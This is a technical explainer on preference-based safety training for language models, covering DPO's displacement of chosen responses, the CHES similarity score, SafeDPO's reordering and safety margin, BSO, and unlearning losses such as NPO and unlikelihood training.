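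The table shows the largest fall in probability between any two training steps, which can overstate the change from start to finish. When "Yes" was the chosen word in OLMo-1B, its probability rose by 0.87 in the first five steps and then fell, but after 100 steps it was still 0.18 above its starting value. The catastrophic shift did not always last. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability after five steps in every run, but by step 25 forms of "no" had replaced it among the top gains. Without the initial supervised fine-tuning, answers with the opposite meaning gained notable probability only in Gemma-2B.

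### How a preference for "No" can favour "Yes"

Razin and colleagues explain these results through the geometry of the model's last layer. The model turns the prompt into a hidden vector, h, and each token has its own vector, called its unembedding. A token's logit is the dot product of the two. DPO moves h in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's, which raises the logit of every token whose unembedding points that way.

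Suppose unembeddings have only two coordinates, one for negation and one for how ordinary a word is. Let "No" be (1, 0.5), "Never" (1.2, −0.5) and "Yes" (−1, 0.5). If "No" is the chosen word and "Never" the rejected one, training moves the hidden state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (−0.2, 1). Adding this vector to the hidden state raises the logit of "No" by 0.3 and that of "Yes" by 0.7, so "Yes" becomes more likely relative to "No". The negation shared by "No" and "Never" mostly cancels in the subtraction, and the model learns mostly to prefer ordinary words. If "Yes" is chosen and "No" rejected, the direction is (−2, 0), which points away from negation and also raises the logits of other forms of "yes".

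Real unembeddings have thousands of coordinates, but Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in all three models. The part of the direction at right angles to the chosen token's unembedding was larger than the part along it. This mechanism requires h to change during training, whereas Yuan and colleagues hold h fixed in their analysis of one-token responses, in which the chosen response gains probability.

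### When training on refusals reduces refusals

Razin and colleagues then looked for catastrophic displacement in a realistic safety task by further training two models that already refused most unsafe requests. They took prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of such requests, and had each model write two answers to every prompt. A judge model labelled whether each answer was a refusal. If only one was, it became the chosen response. Otherwise, a reward model picked the better answer. They trained on about 370 prompts and tested on the rest.

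One pass of DPO, intended only to make the models refuse, made them refuse less often. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. For example, Gemma-2B-IT refused to explain how a terrorist organization could infiltrate a government agency before training, but complied afterward.

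At 32 pairs per update, one pass over the data takes only about a dozen updates. Razin and colleagues used the largest learning rate they tried that still lowered the loss, which was 50 times the rate in their single-token experiments. A lower rate might have done less damage.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, a pair much like "No" and "Never". The two refusals may both begin with an apology and decline in similar words, so lowering the probability of the rejected one also lowers the probability of refusals in general, including the chosen one. The lost probability goes to responses that answer the unsafe request, since most alternatives to refusing are ways of answering.

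When a pair contains a refusal and a harmful answer, the model represents the two responses less similarly, so the downward push falls less on the refusal and more on harmful answers. Razin and colleagues tested this with human-labelled pairs in which the chosen response was always a refusal and the rejected one never was. The chosen responses became more likely, and refusal rates did not drop. The type of pair was not the only difference, because these responses came from a variety of other models and this run used a learning rate one-fifth as large. Still, the chosen responses gained probability even though rejected responses from other models should cause strong squeezing.

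Pairs in which neither response is a refusal are also a problem. When Razin and colleagues trained only on those pairs, or only on pairs of two refusals, refusal rates dropped about as much as with the full dataset. This matters for PKU-SafeRLHF, where GPT-4o-mini judged most of the chosen responses unsafe in the check described earlier. Training harder against harmful responses does not solve the problem with pairs of two refusals, because neither response is labeled unsafe.

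### The CHES score

Razin and colleagues also developed a way to find the pairs most likely to cause displacement before training starts. Their centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score adds up the model's hidden vectors over each response and compares the two sums:

$$
\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2, \qquad H_i = \sum_{k=1}^{|y_i|} h(x, y_{i,<k})
$$

H_w is the sum for the chosen response, and H_l is the sum for the rejected one. Each term h(x, y_{i,<k}) is the hidden vector that the model computes from the prompt and the first k − 1 tokens of the response, and |y_i| is the response's length in tokens. If H_w is (2, 0), the score is 6 − 4 = 2 when H_l is (3, 1) and 2 − 4 = −2 when H_l is (1, 3). A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability.

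The CHES formula resembles the rate equation for the chosen response, whose probability falls under equal weights when s_w · s_l is greater than ‖s_w‖². CHES uses hidden vectors in place of gradients, so it needs only one forward pass over the data. Razin and colleagues derived the score by replacing the varying coefficients in their exact expression with 1. In their tests, a little over 69% of those coefficients were positive on average, so the score is a rough approximation that has to be checked in training.

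The CHES similarity score predicted these falls on UltraFeedback, a general-purpose preference dataset. For each of several models, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs by CHES and trained separately on five groups of 512 pairs, from lowest-scoring to highest. The probability of the chosen responses rose in the lowest-scoring group, and groups with higher scores saw larger falls. Two simpler measures of similarity, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the dot product of their final hidden vectors, did not predict the falls.

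CHES scores also depend on response length. Nearly all dot products between hidden vectors are positive, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms and raises the score. Razin and colleagues therefore used averages instead of sums when they filtered the refusal data. With averages, pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than mixed pairs, as their explanation predicts.

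The score estimates how much the chosen response's probability will fall, but not which responses will gain probability. Training on a high-scoring pair might only shift probability between two polite phrasings. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that much of the displacement in that setting is benign.

### Filtering compared with a supervised term

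Razin and colleagues compared two ways of preventing the drop in refusals. The first kept only the 5% of training pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. The second kept all the pairs and added an anchoring term, in this case a supervised term that directly raises the chosen response's probability. They tried three weights for this term and used the one that gave the highest refusal rate, which was 0.1 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 1 for Gemma-2B-IT.

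| Training data and loss | Share of pairs kept | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, plain DPO | 100% | Llama: 74.4% to 33.4%; Gemma: 80.5% to 54.8% |
| All pairs, DPO with a supervised term | 100% | Prevented the drop |
| Lowest CHES scores, plain DPO | 5% | Raised refusals more than the supervised term did |

Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusals dropped again when the share was larger.

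The filtered set was also very small, at about 18 pairs (5% of 370). That is less than one batch, so a single pass would be one update, compared with about a dozen for the full set. Less training could explain why refusals did not fall, but it does not explain why they rose. Training on a random 5% of the pairs would help separate the effect of choosing better pairs from the effect of training less.

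### Is it wasteful to discard similar pairs?

Two papers from 2026 argue that filtering discards useful information. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted UltraFeedback pairs into three groups by the gap between the two responses' quality ratings. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group, and the results got worse as the gap narrowed. But supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses from the narrow-gap pairs improved the model. Their method, MixDPO, therefore uses DPO for pairs with a wide gap and supervised fine-tuning for the 7,387 pairs with a gap below 0.5.

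Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response could work well when both responses in a pair are refusals, because it makes the model more likely to refuse, but when both are harmful, it would train the model to give the less harmful one. Anyone using the method for safety would first have to check whether the chosen response is itself labeled harmful.

In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep the difficult pairs but do not apply the DPO loss to them. Their method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the model's weights and checks whether each change makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It then combines the results into an update that directly targets both effects, which DPO's loss does not guarantee.

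Neither paper refutes CHES, because both define difficult pairs differently than CHES does. Pang and colleagues use ratings, and ComPO uses the difference in the two responses' likelihoods. Two refusals can receive very different ratings, for example if one is rude and the other considerate, even though the model represents them almost identically. The evidence against discarding pairs with narrow rating gaps therefore doesn't show that discarding pairs with high CHES scores is wrong.

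### A few tokens account for much of the fall

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, argue that no existing explanation, including similar embeddings, covers all losses of this kind. They looked at how the fall is distributed across a response's tokens. A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so a large fall could come from many small changes or a few big ones. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO, most tokens had log-ratios between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest log-ratio in each response was most often around −10. A token with a log-ratio of −10 becomes about 22,000 times less likely and reduces the probability of the whole response by the same factor.

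This helps explain how DPO can improve a model's answers while making the chosen responses much less likely. The model may have stopped using one unusual word and kept everything else.

Im and colleagues suggest that the outliers arise because unlikely tokens dominate the gradient. Their argument divides by the token's probability, but most of that factor cancels, as it does in the similar argument in *Rethinking DPO*. The gradient with respect to the logits is roughly 100 times larger for an almost impossible token than for a token with a probability of 0.99. Unlikely tokens can therefore still dominate, but by much less than the division implies.

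Their remedy is a penalty that keeps the two responses' combined probability close to its starting value:

$$
\lambda \left( \log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)^2
$$

The bars mean that each probability is a geometric average per token, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model can give only three answers: the rejected one with probability 0.4, the chosen one with 0.3, and a third, which is not in the data, with 0.3. If the rejected answer falls to 0.1 and the chosen one to 0.2, the third rises to 0.7. If the total for the rejected and chosen answers has to stay at 0.7, the rejected answer can lose probability only to the chosen one. This protection is weaker with real responses, because keeping the sum of per-token averages constant does not keep the sum of probabilities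 constant.

With this penalty, the chosen responses stayed about as likely as before throughout DPO training on UltraFeedback. The lowest token log-ratios moved closer to zero, while the overall distribution barely changed. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also improved by more than 20% in relative terms on AlpacaEval 2 and by more than 9% on general benchmarks.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis of squeezing to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and proposes a score for finding individual harmful tokens before each update. For safety, the position of an outlier may matter more than its size. If the model avoids an unusual word in the middle of a refusal, it can still refuse in other words. But if it becomes less likely to produce the first word of the refusal, it may start to answer the request instead.

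## What does SafeDPO's safety margin change during training?

SafeDPO reorders DPO's training pairs so that a safe response is always chosen over a harmful one. It also adds a constant Δ, the safety margin, which increases how strongly the model must favor the safe response before the loss becomes small. Kim and colleagues derive the reordering from a rule that the model must never produce a harmful response, and add the margin afterwards to strengthen the effect. On any one pair, the margin makes the gradient larger and keeps it large for longer, but the gradient's direction is the same as in DPO. The margin alone therefore cannot keep the chosen response from becoming less likely.

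### From a ban on harmful responses to a closed-form solution

Kim and colleagues start from the penalised reward problem behind DPO and add a hard constraint that every response the model can produce must be safe, meaning its cost is zero or less. Earlier methods such as SafeRLHF limit only the average cost, so many harmless responses can offset a few very harmful ones.

The constraint becomes part of the reward if every harmful response has a reward of minus infinity:

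$$
r_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } c(x,y) \le 0 \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
\qquad
\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_c(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}
$$

Here r is the reward for helpfulness, c is the cost, and Z(x) rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The formula for the best solution, π*, is the same as in DPO. Because the exponential of minus infinity is zero, harmful responses have zero probability, and the safe responses' probabilities sum to one. The table shows an example with three responses and β = 1.

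| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum without the ban | Optimum with the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions | 0.60 | 2 | 0.886 | 0 |
| Safe and helpful answer | 0.10 | 1 | 0.054 | 0.475 |
| Bare refusal | 0.30 | 0 | 0.060 | 0.525 |

The solution requires the reference model's safe responses to have a total probability of at least some δ > 0 on every prompt. Kim and colleagues consider this assumption mild because a refusal is always possible.

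They also show that a finite penalty C comes close to the same result. It keeps the total probability of harmful responses at or below ε if

$$
C \ge (r_{\max} - r_{\min}) + \beta \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}
$$

Suppose that rewards span 5 points, β is 0.1, and the reference model gives safe responses a total probability of at least 1%. A penalty of 6.15 is then enough to keep the probability of harmful responses to at most 0.1%. The range of rewards accounts for 5 of the 6.15, and the last two terms add the other 1.15.

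### Keep, swap or discard

To train on this reward with DPO's loss, Kim and colleagues need preference pairs that agree with it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a reward of minus infinity loses to any safe response with probability 1, so safety labels are enough to correct the helpfulness preferences without a reward model or a cost model.

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | What SafeDPO does with the pair | Safety margin |
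|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Keeps it | 0 |
| Safe | Harmful | Keeps it | Δ |
| Harmful | Safe | Swaps the two, so the safe response is chosen | Δ |
| Harmful | Harmful | Discards it | none |

SafeDPO would make the breathing exercises the chosen response even if an annotator found the tactics for abusing a pet more helpful. Kim and colleagues prove that DPO's loss on the reordered data equals its loss on ideal data drawn according to r_c.

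SafeDPO discards pairs of two harmful responses because both have zero probability at the optimum, so such pairs never occur in the ideal data. But the model in training is not at the optimum and may still write such responses. If both sampled answers to a prompt were harmful, models probably often give harmful answers to it.

Discarding the pair avoids raising the probability of one harmful response over another, but it also means that training does not directly lower the probability of either. How much this matters depends on the labels. In the check of PKU-SafeRLHF described earlier, GPT-4o-mini judged even the safer response unsafe in more than four-fifths of the pairs. A developer who used those judgments instead of the dataset's own labels would discard most of the data.

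### How the margin enters the gradient

With h = 1 for a harmful response and h = 0 for a safe one, the full loss on a reordered pair is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{SafeDPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_w - \rho_l] - (h_l - h_w)\,\Delta\big)
$$

The label difference h_l − h_w is 1 for a mixed pair (one safe and one harmful response) and 0 for two safe responses. The loss fits a general family of losses with a target margin. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) includes SimPO and DPO with an offset in this family.

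Differentiating the loss on a mixed pair gives the push-up and push-down weights:

$$
d_w = d_l = \beta\,\sigma\big(\Delta - \beta\,[\rho_w - \rho_l]\big)
$$

The two weights are equal at every value of Δ. The table shows the sigmoid factor for β = 0.1, where the scaled margin is β times the pairwise margin.

| Pairwise margin | Scaled margin | Factor with Δ = 0 | Factor with Δ = 2 | Factor with Δ = 10 |
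|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.99995 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.9999 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.0067 | 0.047 | 0.9933 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0003 | 0.5 |

On the first step, Δ = 10 only doubles the push, because DPO's factor is already 0.5 and the factor can't exceed 1. Later in training, when a pair's scaled margin reaches 5, DPO has almost stopped training on that pair, while SafeDPO with Δ = 10 still pushes at more than 99% of full strength, about 148 times as hard as DPO.

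Kim and colleagues use β = 0.1 and Δ = 10 in their main experiments, so the factor drops to one half only when the pairwise margin reaches 100. If the chosen response keeps its original probability and the rejected one is 200 tokens long, a margin of 100 requires each rejected token to become about 39% less likely on average.

As with DPO, though, the loss depends only on the margin between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of +100 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one also give a margin of 100, which leaves the harmful response exactly as likely as before training. Δ therefore raises the required margin but does not directly lower the harmful response's probability.

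Equal weights also keep d_w/d_l at 1, so whether a small step lowers the chosen response's probability still depends on the two gradients, as in DPO. If DPO would lower both responses' probabilities at some point in training, SafeDPO would too, and its larger margin lets both probabilities keep falling for longer. Cherednichenko and Klypa found that chosen responses became much less likely under SafeDPO.

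Δ leaves the gradient's direction unchanged for any single pair, but a training step averages over a batch. In that average, Δ gives mixed pairs (one safe response and one harmful) more weight than pairs of two safe responses, which teach the model what is helpful. The combined step therefore shifts toward separating safe from harmful responses. This shift may matter more than the change in gradient size, because optimizers such as AdamW largely cancel a uniform change in size.

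When the factor is close to 1, the update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one at a constant rate. This is the same update as in the cruder loss that made Rafailov and colleagues' model write "when" over and over. Kim and colleagues say this is why too large a margin can damage a model, and they recommend values of Δ from 0 to 10. But Δ = 10 already produces nearly the same update until the scaled margin passes 5. They saw less helpful answers at Δ = 50, which differs from Δ = 10 mainly in that the update starts to weaken at a pairwise margin of about 500 instead of 100.

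A growing margin doesn't guarantee a change in what the model writes, either. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a failed attempt to make a small Brazilian-Portuguese model safer with ordinary DPO. Each pair contained a good refusal and a harmful answer that the model itself had written. Training reached a margin of 1.0 and ranked nearly all the pairs correctly, yet the model's freely generated answers did not change. The paper attributes this to a small dataset and the model's strong tendency to comply. If the reported margin already includes β = 0.1, as is usual in training software, the gap in log-ratios was only 10. A safety margin would have kept the gradient large for longer, but it is unclear whether that would have changed the answers.

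### Is the optimum really unchanged?

Kim and colleagues state on a conference slide that Δ increases the separation between safe and harmful responses without changing the optimal policy. Their proof considers each type of pair separately. If both responses are safe, Δ drops out of the loss. In a mixed pair, the harmful response already has zero probability at the optimum, so a larger margin makes no difference. Pairs of two harmful responses have been removed from the data.

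The result holds for any Δ. After the reordering, the harmful response in a mixed pair is always the rejected one, and the loss on that pair keeps falling as the margin grows, approaching zero only as the margin goes to infinity. This is true even for Δ = −10, where the factor would start at 0.00005 and training would hardly affect the pair. Because the proof covers both +10 and −10, it can't be used to predict the effect of three passes through the data, the number Kim and colleagues ran.

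The infinite margin causes a problem that researchers had already identified in DPO. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that when one response is always preferred, the optimal gap in rewards goes to infinity. This weakens the KL regularisation that β is supposed to provide, and the model can overfit. IPO was designed to address this problem by giving the margin a finite target.

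SafeDPO's reordering creates the same situation in every mixed pair. For the harmful response, an infinite margin is arguably the aim, since the original rule requires zero probability. But β also no longer limits how far the chosen response's probability can drift. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) adds that IPO doesn't solve this problem, because it too controls only the ratio of the two probabilities, and the optimal policy is almost never unique.

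The optimum also depends on Δ when the labels contain errors. Suppose the same two responses appear many times, with the safety labels reversed in 1% of cases. The best scaled margin is then finite, at 4.6 with Δ = 0 and 14.6 with Δ = 10. At β = 0.1, these correspond to log-ratio gaps of 46 and 146. PKU-SafeRLHF does not repeat pairs like this, but inconsistent labels on very similar responses would have a similar effect.

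Cherednichenko and Klypa argue more generally that preference training rarely converges, so the form of the gradient matters more than the solution training would eventually reach. Kim and colleagues interpret their experiments similarly, finding that Δ mainly affects the course of optimization.

### A margin from a finite penalty

*BSO* criticises SafeDPO's margin as a heuristic and derives one from a finite penalty. Each harmful response loses C from its reward, where SafeDPO's derivation sets the reward to minus infinity. The optimal pairwise margin is then

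$$
\rho_w^* - \rho_l^* = \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) + C\,(h_l - h_w)}{\beta}
$$

Here C does change the target. Suppose a harmful answer's helpfulness reward is 2 points higher than the safe answer's, so annotators prefer the safe answer only 12% of the time. With β = 0.1, the best margin for the safe answer over the harmful one is as follows:

| Objective | Optimal pairwise margin |
|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | −20 |
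| Finite penalty, C = 10 | 80 |
| Finite penalty, C = 30 | 280 |
| SafeDPO after swapping, any Δ | infinite |

One member of the BSO family has the same formula as SafeDPO's loss, with C in place of Δ. *BSO* concludes that SafeDPO is a special case of its family and that the margin follows naturally from the penalised reward.

Although the formulas match, the data differ. The derivation of *BSO* uses the annotators' original helpfulness preferences, which sometimes favour the harmful response and so keep the optimal margin finite. In practice, a large C makes training unstable, so *BSO* also swaps mixed pairs to make the safe response the chosen one, drops pairs of two harmful responses, and trains with a moderate C. After the swap, the safe response is always preferred in mixed pairs, so their optimal margin is infinite again. The finite penalty therefore gives a reason to add a margin,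 but it doesn't describe the margin that either method's training moves toward.

*BSO* also proves that a model matching all the target ratios must be the optimal safe model. The ratios between the probabilities of all possible responses determine each probability, because the probabilities sum to one. A dataset with two responses per prompt gives only one ratio for each prompt, so both responses can become less likely without contradicting the proof.

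### How BSO changes the size of the push

The practical novelty of *BSO* is how strongly its loss reacts to pairs that are far from their target. The loss measures the mismatch with a Bregman divergence, a distance-like measure that can be built from any convex function, called its generator. For a mixed pair, let R be the exponential of C minus the scaled margin. For two safe responses, let R be the exponential of the negative scaled margin. R starts at e^C for mixed pairs and at 1 for pairs of safe responses, and shrinks as the margin grows.

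Every generator gives an update in the same direction as DPO's, multiplied by β and a weight that depends only on R. The table compares four generators at the start of training. KLIEP and LSIF are older methods for estimating ratios between distributions, and SBA stands for scaled Basu's power divergence.

| Generator | Weight | Two safe responses | Mixed pair, C = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, as in SafeDPO | R/(1 + R) | 0.5 | 0.99 |
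| KLIEP | R + 1 | 2 | 149 |
| LSIF | 2R² + 2/R | 4 | about 44,000 |
| SBA with λ = 0.2 | (R^1.2 + R^−0.2)/4 | 0.5 | 101 |

The logistic weight levels off at 1. *BSO* describes this as a weakness because the loss cannot put much extra emphasis on mixed pairs. SBA's weight starts at DPO's weight for two safe responses and grows without limit for mixed pairs, at a rate set by λ.

The main runs used SBA with λ = 0.2 and C = 30. Under the formula, a mixed pair starts with a weight of about 10¹⁵, compared with 0.5 for a pair of two safe responses. Gradient clipping, which scales down any update above a set size, presumably keeps training stable. But if the code follows the formula, mixed pairs at first determine almost all of the update from any batch that contains one. Pairs of two safe responses begin to have a noticeable effect only when the scaled margins approach C.

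*BSO* tested its method on two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, using PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. On both models, the method produced more helpful answers and had a higher harmless ratio than supervised fine-tuning, SafeRLHF, SACPO (which trains for helpfulness and safety in separate stages) and SafeDPO. The advantage was larger on Qwen. BSO also ranked first on both measures for Llama with a second judge, DeepSeek-V4.

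The paper shows these results in plots. It chose C and λ from sweeps on the same benchmark, which may bias the comparison in favor of its method. On Qwen, the best setting was only slightly safer than SafeDPO. The results are therefore better evidence for a gain in helpfulness at similar safety than for stronger suppression of harmful responses.

### How safe SafeDPO makes a model

Kim and colleagues tested SafeDPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model that they first fine-tuned on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. The table gives harmless ratios from both judges and a reward model's helpfulness score, scaled so that the reference model scores 0 and DPO trained for helpfulness scores 10.

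| Method | Harmless ratio, cost model | Harmless ratio, GPT-4 | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 45.5% | 53.0% | 0 |
| DPO, more helpful response chosen | 37.6% | 43.4% | 10 |
| The same, without pairs whose chosen response is harmful | 49.8% | 58.7% | 9.1 |
| DPO, safer response chosen | 75.7% | 83.8% | 0.5 |
| SafeRLHF | 89.0% | 96.6% | 4.2 |
| SACPO | 89.6% | 96.1% | 2.8 |
| SafeDPO, Δ = 10 | 96.9% | 100% | 4.6 |

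SafeDPO had the highest harmless ratio with both judges and was slightly more helpful than the two other specialised methods. GPT-4 judged none of the 798 answers harmful, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. The cost model flagged 25 of the same answers as harmful. Kim and colleagues also applied SafeDPO with the same settings to models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, all of which had harmless ratios between 95.5% and 97.9%. Training took 23 minutes with SafeDPO and almost 10 hours with SafeRLHF, which also trains extra models and generates new responses during training.

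Harmless ratios are only indirect evidence of whether the harmful responses in the training pairs became less likely, but such a large change in behaviour makes it plausible that many did. The test prompts also come from the same dataset as the training prompts, which favours every method trained on it.

### Reordering compared with the margin

Kim and colleagues argue that filtering is not enough and that training must actively penalize harmful responses. But their filtered version of DPO does penalize some of them, because it removes only the pairs whose chosen response is harmful and keeps those in which a safe response was preferred to a harmful one. SafeDPO with Δ = 0 uses the same pairs and adds the swapped ones, so comparing the two isolates the effect of swapping.

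That effect is large. The filtered version had a harmless ratio of about 50%, while Kim and colleagues report that SafeDPO with Δ = 0 roughly matches SafeRLHF's 89%. This is likely because the chosen response in the filtered data is always the more helpful one, so a model can fit every pair by learning only to be helpful. The swapped pairs are the only ones in which the chosen response is safer but less helpful.

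Kim and colleagues added the margin to the other versions of DPO to isolate its effect. The table shows the harmless ratio as measured by the cost model. The values at Δ = 0 differ by about a point from those in the main comparison.

| DPO training data | Δ = 0 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 5 | Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More helpful response chosen | 38.6% | 43.8% | 49.5% | 51.6% |
| The same, without pairs whose chosen response is harmful | 50.5% | 56.0% | 60.5% | 62.1% |
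| Safer response chosen | 76.8% | 86.3% | 90.1% | 93.9% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that SafeDPO's safety comes mainly from the reordering and that the margin is not enough on its own. The first two rows support this, since more than a third of the answers are harmful even at Δ = 10.

The margin looks more important in the last row, where the safer response is always chosen, so mixed pairs are already in the right order, as they are in SafeDPO. Raising Δ from 0 to 10 cut the share of harmful answers there from 23.2% to 6.1%, a reduction of almost three-quarters, and raised the helpfulness score from 1.0 to 3.4. For SafeDPO itself, the share of harmless answers rose from about 89% to 97%, which is a similar proportional reduction in harmful ones. In the first two rows, the margin removed only about a fifth to a quarter of the harmful answers. It seems to amplify what the model already learns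 from the mixed pairs, so it helps most when the safe response is preferred in all of them.

Kim and colleagues wrote in the preprint that SafeDPO's performance is not sensitive to Δ, because its harmless ratio at least matched the other methods' at every value they tried from 0 to 20. But a model that already gives 89% safe answers can gain at most 11 percentage points, so even a small gain may remove a large fraction of the remaining harmful answers.

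In Cherednichenko and Klypa's independent runs, averaged over eight model families, the methods differed less, and plain DPO and SafeDPO were both among the safest. If the chosen response in their DPO data was usually the safe one, this result would fit the last row of the table, where good ordering accounts for most of the safety and the margin adds to it.

The table also suggests that discarding pairs of two harmful responses, as SafeDPO does, is probably better than training on them with DPO, which raises the probability of the more helpful one. In the first row, the margin term has the opposite sign when the chosen response is harmful and the rejected one is safe. At Δ = 10, the initial factor for such a pair is 0.00005, so the pair has almost no effect on training. The main remaining difference from the second row is that the first row still includes pairs of two harmful responses, and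 its harmless ratio is 10.5 points lower. Lowering the probability of both harmful responses in a pair would require a loss that can act on a response without comparing it to another.

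## How do losses that act on the harmful response alone work?

A loss can lower a harmful response's probability without comparing it to another response if the strength of its downward push depends only on that response's own probability. These losses differ mainly in when the push weakens. Several come from machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training examples, such as private data or copyrighted books, from a trained model. They appeal to safety researchers partly because harmful answers are easier to collect than good answers to dangerous prompts.

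### Gradient ascent

Supervised fine-tuning minimises a text's negative log-probability, and gradient ascent maximises the same quantity. The loss for gradient ascent is therefore the harmful response's log-probability, so the push-down weight is always 1. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains that unlearning researchers use gradient ascent because, if training on a text made it likely, reversing that training should roughly undo the effect.

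This loss has no lower bound because a log-probability can decrease without limit. It gives a response that is already 10⁴⁰ times less likely than at the start of training the same weight as on the first step, and models trained this way soon write gibberish.

Within a response, gradient ascent lowers the logits of unlikely tokens the most. With a step size of 1 on the logits, it lowers the logit of a token with probability p by 1 − p. The squeezing effect is also strongest for unlikely tokens.

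### Unlikelihood training

Unlikelihood training minimises −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of an unwanted token. The loss has a minimum of zero, which it reaches when p is zero. Its derivative with respect to log p is p/(1 − p), the token's odds, and this determines how strongly the loss pushes log p down.

| Token probability | Gradient ascent: weight | Change in the token's logit | Unlikelihood: weight | Change in the token's logit |
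|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | −0.01 | 99 | −0.99 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.01 | 1 | −0.99 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

Unlikelihood training therefore pushes hardest on the tokens that the model is most likely to write. In the four-token example of squeezing, where D had a probability of 0.01, it would lower D's logit by only 0.01, so A's probability would barely rise. It also needs no reference model, because the weight depends on the token's current probability, not on how far that probability has moved.

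Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, designed the loss to stop language models from repeating themselves, rather than for unlearning or safety. In their tests, 43% of the word sequences in a model's continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. At each position, their loss penalised tokens from the preceding text while ordinary training raised the probability of the correct next token. A second version penalised phrases that the model repeated in its own continuations. That version acts on what the model currently writes, whereas most safety losses act on a fixed set of recorded answers.

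The formula is close to zero when p is the probability of a whole response. For 100 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, p and the weight are both about 8 × 10⁻³¹. In *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2025) nevertheless write their safety loss with the probability of the whole response. They derive it from ORPO, a preference method that compares the odds of the chosen and rejected responses, by setting the chosen response's odds to 1. The loss changed their models a great deal, so their code presumably uses an average probability per token instead.

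They added the loss to supervised fine-tuning and mixed 1,000 harmful responses into 20,000 ordinary examples. After 500 training steps, OpenAI's moderation tool classified all of Llama 7B's answers to 518 toxic prompts as safe. With only 100 harmful responses in the mix, 55 answers were harmful.

Lu and colleagues attribute this weakness to the loss penalising exact tokens rather than their meaning. Their preferred alternative represents each token as a vector, averages these vectors over the model's predictions for the next token, and pushes the average away from the vector of the harmful token. Words with similar meanings have similar vectors, so the push also affects words close in meaning to the harmful token. With 100 harmful responses, this loss left 5 harmful answers instead of 55 on Llama 7B, and 6 instead of 74 on Llama 13B.

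### Negative preference optimization

NPO judges the harmful response by how far its probability has moved from the reference model's. Zhang and colleagues obtain it by deleting the chosen response's log-ratio from the DPO loss:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta\rho_l) = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta\rho_l}\big), \qquad d_l = 2\,\sigma(\beta\rho_l)
$$

Deleting the chosen log-ratio from the DPO loss is the same as fixing it at zero, so NPO is equivalent to DPO with a hypothetical chosen response whose probability never changes.

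The factor 2/β makes the weight 1 at the start of training, the same as for gradient ascent. With β = 0.1, the weight falls to 0.54 at a log-ratio of −10 and to 0.013 at −50. If the harmful response becomes more likely than it was under the reference model, the weight rises above 1, toward a maximum of 2. The loss can't go below zero.

A smaller β makes the push last longer. When β is close to zero, βρ_l is close to zero as well, so the weight stays near 1 at any log-ratio. The loss shows the same thing when expanded for small β:

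$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} \approx \frac{2\log 2}{\beta} + \rho_l + \frac{\beta\rho_l^2}{4}
$$

The first term is a constant that does not affect training, and the last term disappears as β goes to zero. The remaining term, the log-ratio, differs from the gradient-ascent loss only by another constant. Zhang and colleagues prove this limit and conclude that gradient ascent is a special case of NPO.

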